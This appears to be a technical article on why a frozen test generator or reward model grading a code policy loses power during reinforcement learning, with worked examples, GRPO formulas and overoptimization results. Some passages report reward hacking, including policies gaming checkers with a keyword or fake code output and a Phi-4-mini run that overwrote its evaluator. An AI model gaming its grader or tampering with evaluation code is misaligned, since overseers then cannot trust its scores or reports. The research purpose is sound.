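# How a fixed test generator goes stale as the code model it grades improves

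## How generated tests grade a code policy during training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and shifting it toward the kinds of answer that scored well. Developers of large language models use it widely for programming, because a computer can score each program by running it and comparing the result with a known answer. The model being trained is called the policy or, since it writes code, the coder. A test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should return for it. The score, called the reward, depends on how many tests a program passes.

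Good tests are scarce. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports three to five per problem even in carefully curated benchmarks, too few to reliably separate a correct program from one that handles only common inputs. Many research groups therefore have a second model, called the test generator or tester, write the tests. The tester can learn alongside the policy or be frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the policy trains. As the policy's programs change, tests that exposed many mistakes early in training may expose few later.

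### One training step

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the small task of packing consecutive duplicates of a list into sublists, so that a, a, b becomes [a, a], [b]. The four programs and five tests below are an illustration based on this task.

The policy first samples several programs for the task (eight in Code-A1, four in this example). Program A is correct. Program B reads the first element of the list without checking that it exists, so it crashes on an empty list. Program C groups equal elements from anywhere in the list, not only adjacent ones. Program D builds its result in the wrong shape, so its output is always wrong. The tester then writes five tests, and a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs every program on every test.

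| Input | Expected output | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `['a']` | `[['a']]` | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| `['a','a','b']` | `[['a','a'],['b']]` | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| `['b','b','b']` | `[['b','b','b']]` | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| `['a','b','a']` | `[['a'],['b'],['a']]` | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `[]` | `[]` | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Reward (pass rate) | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
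| Advantage | | +0.91 | +0.39 | +0.39 | −1.69 |

The last row turns rewards into a direction for learning. Several of the systems that train on generated tests use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each program only with the others that the policy wrote for the same task. For a group of G programs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of program i is

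Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write that program again, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the table the mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.38. Programs B and C are wrong, yet both come out positive, because D pulls the mean down. A stricter rule gives a reward of 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. Under it A would receive +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, describe the all-or-nothing rule as standard for code; Code-A1 uses the pass rate.

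*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for tasks with nearly uniform results. If seven of eight programs pass under the all-or-nothing rule, the one that fails receives −2.65, compared with −1 in an evenly split group. One mistaken test result can therefore have a large effect. When all eight rewards are equal, the numerator is zero for every program and the policy learns nothing from the task. *OR Else* (2026) sets a small minimum for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

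### Wrong tests and weak tests

A generated test can mislead training in two ways. It may state the wrong answer:

`assert pack(['a','b','a']) == [['a','a'],['b']]`

The correct program A fails this test, and the faulty program C passes it. Or the test may be right but too easy:

`assert pack(['a']) == [['a']]`

Program B passes this one, although it crashes on an empty list.

Xu and colleagues define a rate for each kind of failure. Write R for a program known to be correct and (x, y) for a generated test with input x and expected output y. The soundness error, e, is the share of tests whose expected output is wrong. The catch rate, c, is the chance that a test is correct and a given wrong program P fails it:

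e = Pr[R(x) ≠ y]

c(P) = Pr[R(x) = y and P(x) ≠ y]

For the five tests in the table, e is 0, and c is 1/5 for program B, 1/5 for C and 1 for D. A tester therefore has a separate catch rate for each wrong program. Xu and colleagues summarise these rates for a set of candidates by taking the lowest, which is the rate for the wrong program that is hardest to expose.

A test generator can have a low soundness error and still a low catch rate. Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, write tests for 323 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The tests agreed with a trusted solution 99.4% of the time, but the average test exposed only 9.3% of that solution's mutants, which are copies with small, deliberate faults. Mutants are not the mistakes a policy really makes, and a whole suite catches more than its average test. Soundness also varies widely with the model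 and set-up. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system named CURE, reports that 50.9% of Qwen3-4B's tests were correct on a different selection of LiveCodeBench problems. The figure for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 28.6%, and the rest of its tests were wrong or unusable.

### What a reference solution can repair

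If a correct program for the task already exists, called a reference solution, the trainer can run it on each generated input and compare its output with the expected one. Code-A1 discards inputs that crash the reference, removes duplicates, and replaces wrong expected outputs with the reference's outputs. This turns the unsound test above into a correct test that catches program C. Measured against the reference, e falls to zero, and c may rise slightly because the repair keeps useful inputs that had wrong expected outputs.

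The repair adds no new inputs. Suppose the tester never writes a test with the empty list. Programs A and B then pass everything, C and D each fail something, and the all-or-nothing rule gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training reinforces the program that crashes on the empty list as strongly as the correct one, and running the reference doesn't change that. A blind spot is an error that a tester's tests rarely or never expose. Wang and colleagues describe a real one from Code-A1, where the task was to find all triples of numbers in a list that sum to zero. An early program mishandled repeated triples but passed both the human-written tests and the tests the tester wrote before its training. A list such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] exposes the error.

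The check also assumes that the reference meets the requirement and that the test ignores incidental behaviour, as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of the field. For example, if a task asks for sorted records but doesn't specify the order of ties, a test that copies the reference's tie order will fail correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) guards against mistaken references by keeping a generated test set only if at least two verified human solutions agree on every output.

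### Three meanings of "fixed"

Papers use "fixed" for three arrangements that respond differently when the policy changes. The simplest is a stored test suite, a list of inputs and outputs written by people or a model. Nobody alters it during training, so it does not respond to the policy at all. Zhang (2026) stresses in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that if a wrong program passes such a suite once, it will pass every time, so the error does not average out over repeated attempts as random noise would.

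A frozen tester whose prompt contains only the task can write new tests at every step. The tests vary because the model samples its output at random, but the probability of any particular test does not change. If one suite in fifty includes the empty list at step 10, one in fifty still includes it at step 1,000, whatever mistakes the policy makes by then. Fresh sampling helps catch errors that the tester checks for occasionally, since a program that passes one suite may fail the next, but it cannot shift the tests toward errors that have become more common.

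ZeroCoder's baselines compare these two arrangements. In one, the starting model wrote a synthetic test suite once; in the other, new tests were generated throughout training. Both trained the model only as a coder, with the all-or-nothing reward and without a reference check. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the average score on code benchmarks fell from 34.7 to 31.1 with the stored suite and to 32.9 with fresh tests. Fan and colleagues suggest that a tester that does not improve can no longer tell correct programs from plausible faulty ones. Unsound tests explain the drop at least as easily. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, 69.1% of this model's tests were correct before training; if errors were independent, a correct program would pass only about 16% of five-test suites. The tester in the second baseline may also have changed, because ZeroCoder uses one model for both roles, and training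 it as a coder can change the tests it writes.

In the third arrangement, the frozen tester receives the program along with the task. The tester in *RLAC* (2025), which the paper calls a critic, also reads the program and proposes a test that the program seems likely to fail. RLAC's main method trains this critic jointly with the coder and uses a fixed critic only as a comparison. A frozen tester that reads the program still writes different tests when the policy changes, because it receives different programs. How closely the tests follow the policy depends on the tester's skill at finding faults in code. It can target a newly common bug only if it can recognise bugs of that kind. Code-A1 gives a rough idea of how much reading the program helps. When Wang and colleagues removed the program from the tester's prompt, the 1.5-billion-parameter coder's score on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short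 functions, dropped from 72.69% to 68.66%. The tester was learning in both runs, though, so the comparison does not show how well a frozen tester that reads the program would have done.

### Reasons to freeze a tester

Training a test generator to keep up with the policy can also make its tests worse. A generator that learns alongside the coder may learn to write easy tests, especially when a single model plays both roles and is rewarded as the coder for passing them. Careless reward design has a similar effect even when the two models are separate. Wang and colleagues argue in the CURE paper that rewarding tests that all correct programs pass favours trivial tests, since every correct program also passes a test that checks nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* avoided a generator already trained with reinforcement learning for a related reason. Its tests come from a 32-billion-parameter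 checkpoint that had only learned from examples, which lowers the risk that the generator has already collapsed into a narrow pattern favoured by its rewards.

Freezing the tester also avoids training a second model and keeps the grader the same throughout the run. It does not always do visible harm. The CURE team used tests from a fully trained 4-billion-parameter tester as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter coder. After 150 steps, the coder's gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests. This shows that a good frozen tester can work for 150 steps, but not how much longer it would keep working.

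### What counts as staleness

Staleness is the loss of discriminating power that occurs when the policy changes but the tester stays the same. Discriminating power is how well the tester separates correct programs from the wrong programs that the current policy writes. Let c̄ₜ be the catch rate averaged over the wrong programs that the policy writes at training step t. With a stored suite or a task-only tester, c(P) stays fixed for any one program P, but c̄ₜ can still fall because the policy writes a different mix of wrong programs. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, raised the general concern that an old reward model, a model trained to score answers, may not be enough to supervise the current policy as training proceeds.

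A tester can also be bad from the first step, in which case a poor result is not evidence of staleness. Such a tester is wrong if e is high at the start, and weak if c̄₀ is low. A low score at the end of a run is not enough to distinguish these cases from staleness. That requires measuring the same tester on wrong programs from both an early policy and a late one.

Zhang's experiment shows how weak tests can be at the start of training. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coder on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds, in two versions. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used the extra tests from an extended edition, MBPP+, about a hundred per task. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones counted as false positives. Their share was already at its long-run level within the first training steps and did not grow, even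 when training continued for twice as long. In an audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives from this model's runs, 47.57% were judged to be wrong code, and the rest were attributed to quirks of the test suites. The model already produced the same wrong outputs before training.

That pattern fits a test suite that had gaps from the start much better than one that became less effective during training, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It does not quite rule out a falling catch rate, because Zhang counted how many incorrect programs passed. If a policy writes fewer incorrect programs overall while the number that pass holds steady, the tests are missing a larger share of its remaining errors.

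## Why an unchanged tester catches fewer of the remaining errors

A frozen tester's average catch rate falls because training the code model removes the errors the tester catches and leaves the ones it misses. A made-up example shows how fast the rate can fall.

### Two rounds of selection

Suppose that 40% of the programs a policy writes for some task are correct, 40% have bug A and 20% have bug B. A frozen tester is given only the task and writes a new test for each program. All its tests are sound, so correct programs always pass. A program with bug A fails 95% of the time, and one with bug B fails 10% of the time. In the list-packing task, bug A could be returning a result of the wrong shape, which nearly every test exposes, and bug B could be crashing on the empty list.

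The example imitates training by multiplying each group's share by its pass rate, then rescaling the shares to add up to 100%. In the first round, the correct programs keep all 40 of their percentage points, bug A keeps 2 of its 40, and bug B keeps 18 of its 20. The total is 60, so the overall pass rate is 60%, and dividing each group's remaining points by 60 gives the second column of figures.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
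|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 40% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Programs with bug A | 40% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Programs with bug B | 20% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| Pass rate | 60% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Share of wrong programs caught | 66.7% | 18.5% | 10.5% |

The bottom row is c̄ₜ, the catch rate averaged over the policy's current errors. At the start, two thirds of the wrong programs have bug A, so the average is closer to 95% than to 10%. Two rounds later, almost every wrong program has bug B, so the average has dropped nearly to bug B's rate of 10%, even though the tester hasn't changed.

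The policy has improved and would continue to improve. Each further round favours correct programs over bug B by a factor of 1/0.9, which brings accuracy to about 85% after ten rounds and 94% after twenty. But a passing grade now carries less information. At the start, a pass raised the probability that a program was correct from 40% to 66.7%, a gain of 27 percentage points. After one round the gain is 4 points, and after two it is 2.

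A stored suite would stop catching errors sooner. Suppose 5% of the programs with bug A and 90% of those with bug B pass the suite. The same programs pass every time, so after one round all the remaining programs pass and the catch rate is zero. Accuracy then stays at 66.7% unless the policy writes new variants of bug B that the suite happens to catch.

Reweighting is a reasonable simplification of GRPO. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) group a policy's answers to one prompt into recurring types and work out how GRPO's average update changes each type's share. Types with above-average reward grow and the others shrink, which they compare to natural selection. GRPO moves in small steps, so one round of reweighting represents many training steps. The pace also differs, because in their equations learning is fastest when about half of the answers are correct and slows down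 near 0% and 100%.

For a reward of 1 or 0, the direction of learning in this model depends on a single number:

J = Pr[a correct program passes] − Pr[a wrong program passes]

If J is positive, the share of wrong programs falls to zero. If J is zero, the share only drifts at random, and if J is negative, it rises to one. When all tests are sound, the first term is 1, so J equals c̄ₜ, which falls from 0.67 to 0.11 in the example. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change during training, but their main results cover the case where J keeps its sign. They conclude that in this case noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

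Real runs stop after a limited number of steps, so a model that learns more slowly usually learns less. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists results from the same experiments at J = 0.3. The final score was 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct code, and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong code.

In the model, every wrong type also has the same chance of passing, so the wrong answers spread evenly over the available types. A tester with uneven catch rates would instead concentrate them in the types it rarely catches. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that all tasks share one set of weights in real training. A policy that stops making bug A on one task may stop making it on others, and it may also start making errors it never made before.

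### When nearly every program passes

If each program passes independently with probability 0.97, all eight programs in a GRPO group pass with probability 0.97⁸, or 78%, and every advantage in the group is then zero. At the start of the example, when the pass rate was 60%, all eight programs passed in fewer than 2% of groups. After one round, they passed in 60% of groups. Saturation is the state in which nearly every program passes, so most groups have no differences in reward to compare.

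Assuming independence is optimistic here because tasks differ in difficulty. A 97% pass rate more likely averages many tasks that the policy always passes with some that it often fails. If the policy always passes 90% of tasks and passes the rest 70% of the time, the overall rate is still 97%, but 91% of groups pass entirely. For any mixture of tasks with the same average, at least 78% of groups pass entirely.

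In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured how far real groups depart from independence. The study sampled eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each of 24,998 mathematics problems and scored them with four rule-based checkers. In 65% to 67% of the groups, all eight answers received the same reward, compared with about 9% to 10% if every problem had the same pass rate. Xin warns that differences in difficulty between problems could account for much of this gap. The result is also not a measurement of saturation, because only about a quarter of the answers were accepted, so many of these groups must have failed entirely. In practice, the average pass rate is a poor guide to how many groups still carry a signal.

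She adds that a zero advantage does not always mean a zero update. Many GRPO set-ups penalize the policy for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and that penalty still applies when all the rewards are equal. It pulls the policy back toward the reference copy regardless of whether the programs work.

The groups that still have mixed results are less informative than they look. In the third column of the table, a typical mixed group has one failure and seven passes. The failing program is wrong, because the tests are sound. But on average about two of the seven passing programs have bug B, and training reinforces them exactly as much as the correct ones. Some training methods discard uniform groups and sample new ones, which saves computation but doesn't help the tests distinguish the programs with bug B from the correct ones.

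In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the loss of usable advantages as a problem that worsens as reinforcement learning continues. Their results also suggest how much error a high score can conceal. When they made the tests for a pool of programs harder over several rounds, the average chance that a program passed every test fell from 43.80% to 31.22%, although the models that wrote the programs did not change. Some of that drop may come from new tests with wrong expected outputs.

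A controlled experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), reported in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, comes closest to showing the whole process. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add decimal numbers, a task with exactly computable answers, and deliberately made the checker accept any wrong answer close enough to the true one. The checker's rule never changed, but by about step 50 it was accepting nearly 100% of wrong answers, because the models had stopped giving answers that were far off. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, and accuracy levelled off below what training with a clean checker achieved. The fault was artificial, however, and arithmetic answers have an obvious measure of closeness that programs lack.

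### When wrong code earns more than correct code

Saturation stops progress without making the policy worse. Suppose the tester never catches bug B, so c is 0 for those programs instead of 0.1. Correct programs and programs with bug B then always pass, so reweighting preserves the two-to-one ratio between them. Accuracy rises from 40% to 66.7% as bug A disappears, and stays there. It can fluctuate slightly because each group is a small random sample, but it has no systematic tendency to fall.

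Zhang's comparison of weak and strong test suites for MBPP fits this pattern. The policy trained on the weak suite earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the policy trained on the strong one. On held-out tasks, it scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 higher.

Rewarding wrong and correct code equally is harmless only when the group also contains correct programs to share the reward. Zhang found that in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so wrong programs received all of the positive advantage. On tasks where the weak suite's passes were all false positives before training, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained any correct program. Still, groups whose only passes were false positives did not become more common during training.

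Accuracy can fall only if something favours the wrong code. One possibility is a tester that consistently misreads the task. Suppose that 10% of its tests are unsound, so correct programs pass 90% of the tests, while a wrong program built on the same misreading passes all of them. If 80% of programs are correct at first, reweighting by pass rate leaves about 58% correct after ten rounds and 33% after twenty. Accuracy falls faster under the all-or-nothing rule. With five independent tests per program, a correct program passes all five only 59% of the time, and accuracy drops below half within three rounds. In this kind of failure, called exploitation, wrong programs receive more reward than correct ones, so training makes the policy worse.

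A short formula shows when unsound tests can do this. Let s(P) be the share of unsound tests whose mistaken output a wrong program P happens to produce. A correct program passes a share 1 − e of the tests. Program P passes 1 − e − c(P) by satisfying sound tests and e·s(P) by agreeing with unsound ones. The difference between the two pass rates is

c(P) − e·s(P)

In the misreading example c is 0, e is 0.1 and s is 1, so the difference is −0.1. The sign can change without the tester getting worse. The policy only has to move from errors the tester often catches to errors it rarely catches and whose outputs match the tester's mistakes.

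Wang and colleagues derive the same quantity in the CURE paper and call it μ. They prove that, as the number of tests grows, correct programs reliably outscore wrong ones if and only if μ is positive. They also argue that μ is usually positive because unsound tests seldom favour wrong programs. An output can be wrong in many ways, so a faulty test and a faulty program rarely agree on the same wrong output. The exceptions Wang and colleagues name include testers with low accuracy, ambiguous tasks, and tasks whose answer is one of two values. In a yes-or-no task, a program and a test that are both wrong about an input always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

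Running a reference solution to correct the expected outputs sets e to zero and removes this pressure, but others remain. For example, a wrong program may be easier to write. Suppose that a policy tries the full algorithm in 80% of its attempts, that 60% of these are correct, and that the tests catch the rest. In the other 20% of its attempts, it writes a shortcut that falls in the blind spot and always passes. Accuracy starts at 48%. If training reinforced only the programs that passed, accuracy would rise to 71% and stay there. But the policy cannot fully predict which of its full attempts will succeed. If training could only change how often it tries each approach, the full algorithm would get an average reward of 0.6 and the shortcut would get 1, and five rounds would cut accuracy to 14%. Real training presumably does some of both.

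Egashira and colleagues observed something like this in further runs, where their checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then did the arithmetic mostly as before. When it was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text followed by a made-up output. According to Gupta and Joshi, the "Certainly" policy answered 64.3% of the problems correctly and the "python" policy 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. Both words earned the same reward for a wrong answer, and the difference in accuracy came from the habits the policy learned with each word.

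The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues report a total collapse under a checker that at first accepted very few wrong answers. They also found that a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the true value could cause a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides produced only a plateau, even though it made more mistakes.

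A program can also earn reward by detecting the test. It might recognise particular inputs and return stored answers, or interfere with the code that runs the tests. Gupta and Joshi list a run in which Phi-4-mini, a small language model, could overwrite its evaluator. By the end, 99.9% of its answers overwrote the evaluator and 1.2% were correct. Better tests would not have prevented this, because the model had bypassed them.

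### How many tests a reliable choice needs

The catch rate and the soundness error also determine how safely tests can pick out one program from several, a procedure called best-of-N. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for it. Take N candidate programs and K generated tests, and select the program that passes the most tests. Let c be the lowest catch rate among the wrong candidates. Then

Pr[the selected program is wrong] ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−K(c − e)² / 2)

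The proof compares one correct candidate with one wrong one. Each test changes the correct candidate's lead by at most one point and raises it by at least c − e on average, so the expected lead after K tests is at least K(c − e). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that the lead is zero or negative. Adding up this chance over at most N − 1 wrong candidates gives the bound.

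With N = 16, K = 160 and e = 0.1, the bound is about 0.00004 when c is 0.5 and 6.7 when c is 0.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the second bound guarantees nothing. The margin c − e has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, and because the bound depends on the square of this margin, restoring the original guarantee would take sixteen times as many tests, or 2,560.

Selection can still work when the bound is above 1. For c = 0.2 and e = 0.1, a normal approximation gives about a 1% chance that one wrong program ties with or beats a correct one after 160 tests, even if the wrong program agrees with every unsound test. With fifteen such programs, the chance that at least one does so is at most about 17%. Xu and colleagues mostly used one test per candidate, so K was only 16 on TACO, a collection of programming problems, and the bound would have fallen below 1 only with a margin of at least 0.58. Selection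 still raised the accuracy of their trained 1.5-billion-parameter model from 12.31% to 20.52%, and to 22.13% with four tests per candidate.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- At least one candidate is correct.
- Every generated input is valid for the task.
- The lowest catch rate c is greater than e.
- The tests are independent of one another once the candidates are fixed.

Independence is the easiest of these to violate without noticing, because a tester that misreads a task may repeat the mistake in many of its tests. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing K with an effective number of tests when this happens. A formula from survey sampling, which Xin applies to groups of answers, gives this number as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between tests. At a correlation of 0.05, 160 tests are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the bound at c = 0.5 rises from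 0.00004 to about 3.6.

In the reweighting example, the average catch rate falls because the easily caught bug disappears, but the lowest catch rate stays the same because bug B was there from the start. The selection bound depends on the lowest catch rate, so it weakens when the policy starts writing errors that are harder to catch than any it wrote before. This can plausibly happen as the policy improves and replaces crude mistakes with programs that fail only on rare inputs.

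### Signs of staleness in a run

The most direct sign of a stale tester is a falling catch rate on the policy's current errors. To measure this rate, the trainer takes recent programs from the policy, finds the wrong ones with a more trusted grader, such as a large held-out test suite, and runs the tester on them. Wrong programs saved from early in training serve as a control. If the catch rate falls on new errors but holds steady on the saved ones, the policy now makes errors that the tester is worse at catching. If it falls on both, the tester itself has changed, which can happen when one model writes both code and tests.

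Few researchers have made this measurement. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all the error rates in their survey come from a fixed set of outputs, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. The measurement also becomes harder as the policy improves. A batch of 256 programs from a policy that is 95% correct contains about 13 wrong ones, too few to reliably tell a catch rate of 10% from one of 25%. Zhang's audit showed that the trusted grader also makes mistakes.

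The false-positive share, the proportion of passing programs that are wrong, is easier to track but can be misleading. In the reweighting example it improves slightly, from 33% to 29% to 27%, while the catch rate drops from 66.7% to 10.5%.

The share of all-pass groups can be calculated from the existing rewards. When it rises, the tests are separating fewer programs. The cause could be a stale tester or a policy that has mastered its tasks, so someone has to check a sample of those groups with stronger tests. In the example, about 27% of the programs in the all-pass groups would be wrong after two rounds.

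The third measure is the gap between the pass rate on generated tests and the pass rate on held-out tests. Growth in the gap is more informative than its size, because tests that were weak from the beginning produce a gap at step 0. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with a fixed rule-based logic checker in which the training reward and the true reward began to separate only at about step 250. If the held-out tests are perfect, the gap in the reweighting example is 20 points at the start, 27 after one round and 26 after two, so most of the loss in catch rate barely shows up in it. In the misreading example, the gap grows from 12 points to 64 over twenty rounds. Both examples end with a pass rate of about 97% on the generated tests, but 71% of the programs are correct in the reweighting example and 33% in the misreading example.

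## Overoptimization against a frozen reward model

The best-known measurements of continued training against a frozen grader come from reward models rather than tests. A reward model is usually a language model trained to score answers using people's choices between pairs of them. Training a policy to increase this score, called the proxy reward, tends to improve its answers at first. Overoptimization begins when the proxy reward keeps rising but the answers get worse.

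### A model in place of human judges

Finding that point requires a trusted score for many answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality.

Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then froze each proxy and optimized a policy against it. In most runs, the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family, already trained on human-written answers to a wide range of instructions.

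They optimized it in two ways. The first was best-of-N selection, which used the proxy score instead of test results and left the policy's weights unchanged. The second was reinforcement learning, which updated the weights using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method GRPO is based on.

To track how far the policy had moved from its starting point π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance:

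KL = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y from the new policy π

The distance is zero if the two policies are identical. It is ln 100, or about 4.6, if the new policy gives only the best 1% of the old policy's answers, in their original proportions. For best-of-N, it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 when N = 1,000.

### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL distance and R the gain in average gold reward over the initial policy. Two formulas fit the results:

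- Best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a describes how much the policy gains early on, and b describes how strongly overoptimization reduces that gain. Both vary with the method and the proxy.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

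d = exp(a/b − 1)

If a/b = 3, the gain peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, which is a KL distance of e⁴, or about 55. The policy has 85% of the peak gain at a quarter of that distance and 61% at four times the distance, and the gain reaches zero near a distance of 403. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little of the gain. However, the peak's position depends heavily on a/b. It would be near 20 with a/b = 2.5 and near 148 with a/b = 3.5.

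Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they then sampled up to N = 60,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for a single peak, proving that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger.

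KL distance is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy for a similar gain. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold reward is also normally distributed, each unit of proxy reward gained brings on average

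Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

units of gold reward. With equal variances that is half a unit, which is disappointing but still positive. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training data, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

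### Proxy size, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold reward fell. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, while b decreased smoothly. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Four times as much new data improved results substantially, but training four times on the same small dataset did not.

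The result for policy size complicates the idea that a fixed grader goes stale as the model it grades improves. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization. Both policies reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, so the larger one did not overoptimize sooner. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results.

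These results suggest that staleness depends on how far training moves a policy from where it began. If it were simply a matter of a capable policy exploiting a weak grader, the larger policy should have peaked earlier. Gao and colleagues had expected that, and they suggest that a larger policy may just imitate the human demonstrations more accurately. They tested only two sizes, and neither policy was trained on code. Their result also leaves open whether a larger coder makes subtler mistakes from the start. If it does, a frozen tester would be weak from the outset rather than stale.

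Many GRPO set-ups penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not raise it at any given KL distance. It worked much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Later measurements of the same curves

Some newer reward models show the same problem. *APLOT* (2025) trained proxies based on an 8-billion-parameter model and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Under best-of-N, the gold scores for several existing methods levelled off or fell beyond a KL distance of 2, while those for the paper's own method kept rising throughout the tested range.

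Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied three of them to summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Unlike in the earlier result, policy size mattered. A 1-billion-parameter policy deteriorated almost at once, while a 6.9-billion-parameter one held up better. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because in these methods the policy also acts as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger grader.

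Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL distance of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is on average about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. A KL distance of K is enough to select the best of roughly eᴷ answers, but M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the proxy has no information about the rest. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain. In this simplified model, optimizing further against a frozen proxy brings no more gain once its limited information about quality is used up.

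The test of the data part of the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). It measured the highest gold reward each proxy reached under best-of-N, with N up to 8,192. When the labels contained no noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm of M did almost as well. Returns diminish quickly in either case. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

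The law caps the gain but does not predict a fall. Aouad and colleagues also never trained a policy. They selected or reweighted answers from one fixed 4-billion-parameter model, which had also supplied the answers for the proxies' training data. About a third of the training prompts involved coding, but the gold model scored those answers without running any programs.

### Where tests differ from reward models

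A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores an unfamiliar answer, and its score can be far too high. Running a test avoids this problem because programs that return the same output get the same result, however unfamiliar their code is. If the test generator sees only the task, unfamiliar code can't affect the tests it writes, though the policy can still shift toward errors that those tests miss. A generator that reads the program is closer to a reward model, because unfamiliar code may lead it to write worse tests.

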